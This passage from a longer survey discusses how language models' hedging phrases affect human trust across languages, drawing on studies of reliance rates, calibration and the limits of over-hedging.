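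Teaching models to hedge well is harder across languages, because speakers of different languages hedge differently. The MetaFaith tests covered only English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer the same exam questions in five languages, with an epistemic marker in each answer. GPT-4o used strong markers in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones, while 59% of the markers in its Japanese answers were weak. This fits what linguists have found about speakers of these languages.

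GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. If a developer translates an English list of hedges into other languages, the phrases may not mean the same thing to readers or indicate the same level of accuracy.

### What hedges do to trust

Readers clearly respond to strong differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people said they would rely on answers with various openings:

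| Opening | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's …" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess …" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's …" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's …" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's …" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's …" | 96% |

The figures for "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm fairly sure" are 16 points apart, though the phrases mean much the same. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on boosters, so readers can trust a model too much even when it doesn't claim certainty.

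To compare languages, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. The participants saw difficult geography questions in English and in their other language, each with only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's …". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, guided mainly by this wording.

The researchers multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share of such answers that were wrong:

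| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

People relied more on answers with any kind of marker, even a weak one, in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o's frequent hedges in Japanese therefore protected readers from overreliance less than an English speaker might expect.

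The last row is only an estimate. It combines reliance figures from geography questions with error rates from exam questions. It also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, but a reader who sees the full answer might recognize some of the errors.

### From trust to correct decisions

A drop in reliance is useful only if it affects the right answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a reader looks up every hedged answer and accepts the rest:

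| Hedged answers | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| 30, chosen at random | 70 | about 14 |
| 30, including 15 of the wrong ones | 70 | 5 |

A study that measured only trust would find the same effect in the last two rows, because the reader accepts 70 answers in both, even though the number of mistakes is very different. The phrase ratings and the bilingual experiment measure how wording changes whether people rely on an answer, so they can't show whether people end up with more correct answers.

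*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the model's, and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers chose, for each answer, an explanation whose wording matched the model's confidence, although people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated.

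They applied this selection to ratings they had already collected, so the result is an estimate of how readers would respond to a model that chose its wording this way. It also covers only what people believe about an answer, and someone may correctly judge an answer doubtful but still act on it because checking takes too long.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define good hedging by what readers can do with the answer. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a reader might use a page about an old bridge to estimate the chance that it opened before 1935.

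This definition works for long answers, and nobody has to decide in advance what "probably" means. But it depends on the reader, so the same text could be well calibrated for an engineer but not for a tourist. Band and colleagues also train the model with scoring rules like the squared penalty, which they apply to the reader's forecasts instead of the model's stated confidence.

Some evidence suggests that hedges improve people's decisions as well as making them more cautious. MetaFaith, by Liu and colleagues, cites studies in which expressed uncertainty made teams of people and AI systems more accurate. Liu and colleagues also warn that people may rely too heavily on overconfident answers, citing 2024 work by Kim and colleagues on user reliance, trust and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

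There is less evidence that the hedging methods themselves help readers. In the human tests of MetaFaith and the reinforcement-learning method, people judged the quality of answers, and Yeh and colleagues used simulated readers. A better test would have people decide real questions using model answers in which hedges either follow the model's confidence or appear equally often but at random.

### When every answer is hedged

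If a model hedges everything, readers can't use the hedges to pick out the doubtful answers. They can either look up every answer, in which case the model has saved them no work, or ignore the hedges and accept every mistake.

Such a model can still be well calibrated, like the one described earlier that states 60% for every answer. But the squared penalty averages 0.24 for that earlier model and 0.15 for the equally accurate model that states 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest.

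How well a model can separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones depends on how informative its confidence is. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. If it hedged those answers instead, it would state fewer than 38 of the 75 correct answers in every hundred plainly. Better training can match a model's wording to its confidence, but it can't make that confidence more informative.

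Readers may also give hedges less weight when they see them often. In the bilingual experiment, the same people gave hedges less weight in Japanese, where speakers use them more often, than in English. Rathi and colleagues didn't vary how often a model hedged within one language, so other differences between the languages could explain this. But if readers adjust in the same way to an assistant that always says "perhaps", they may ignore the word even when the model's answers really do vary.
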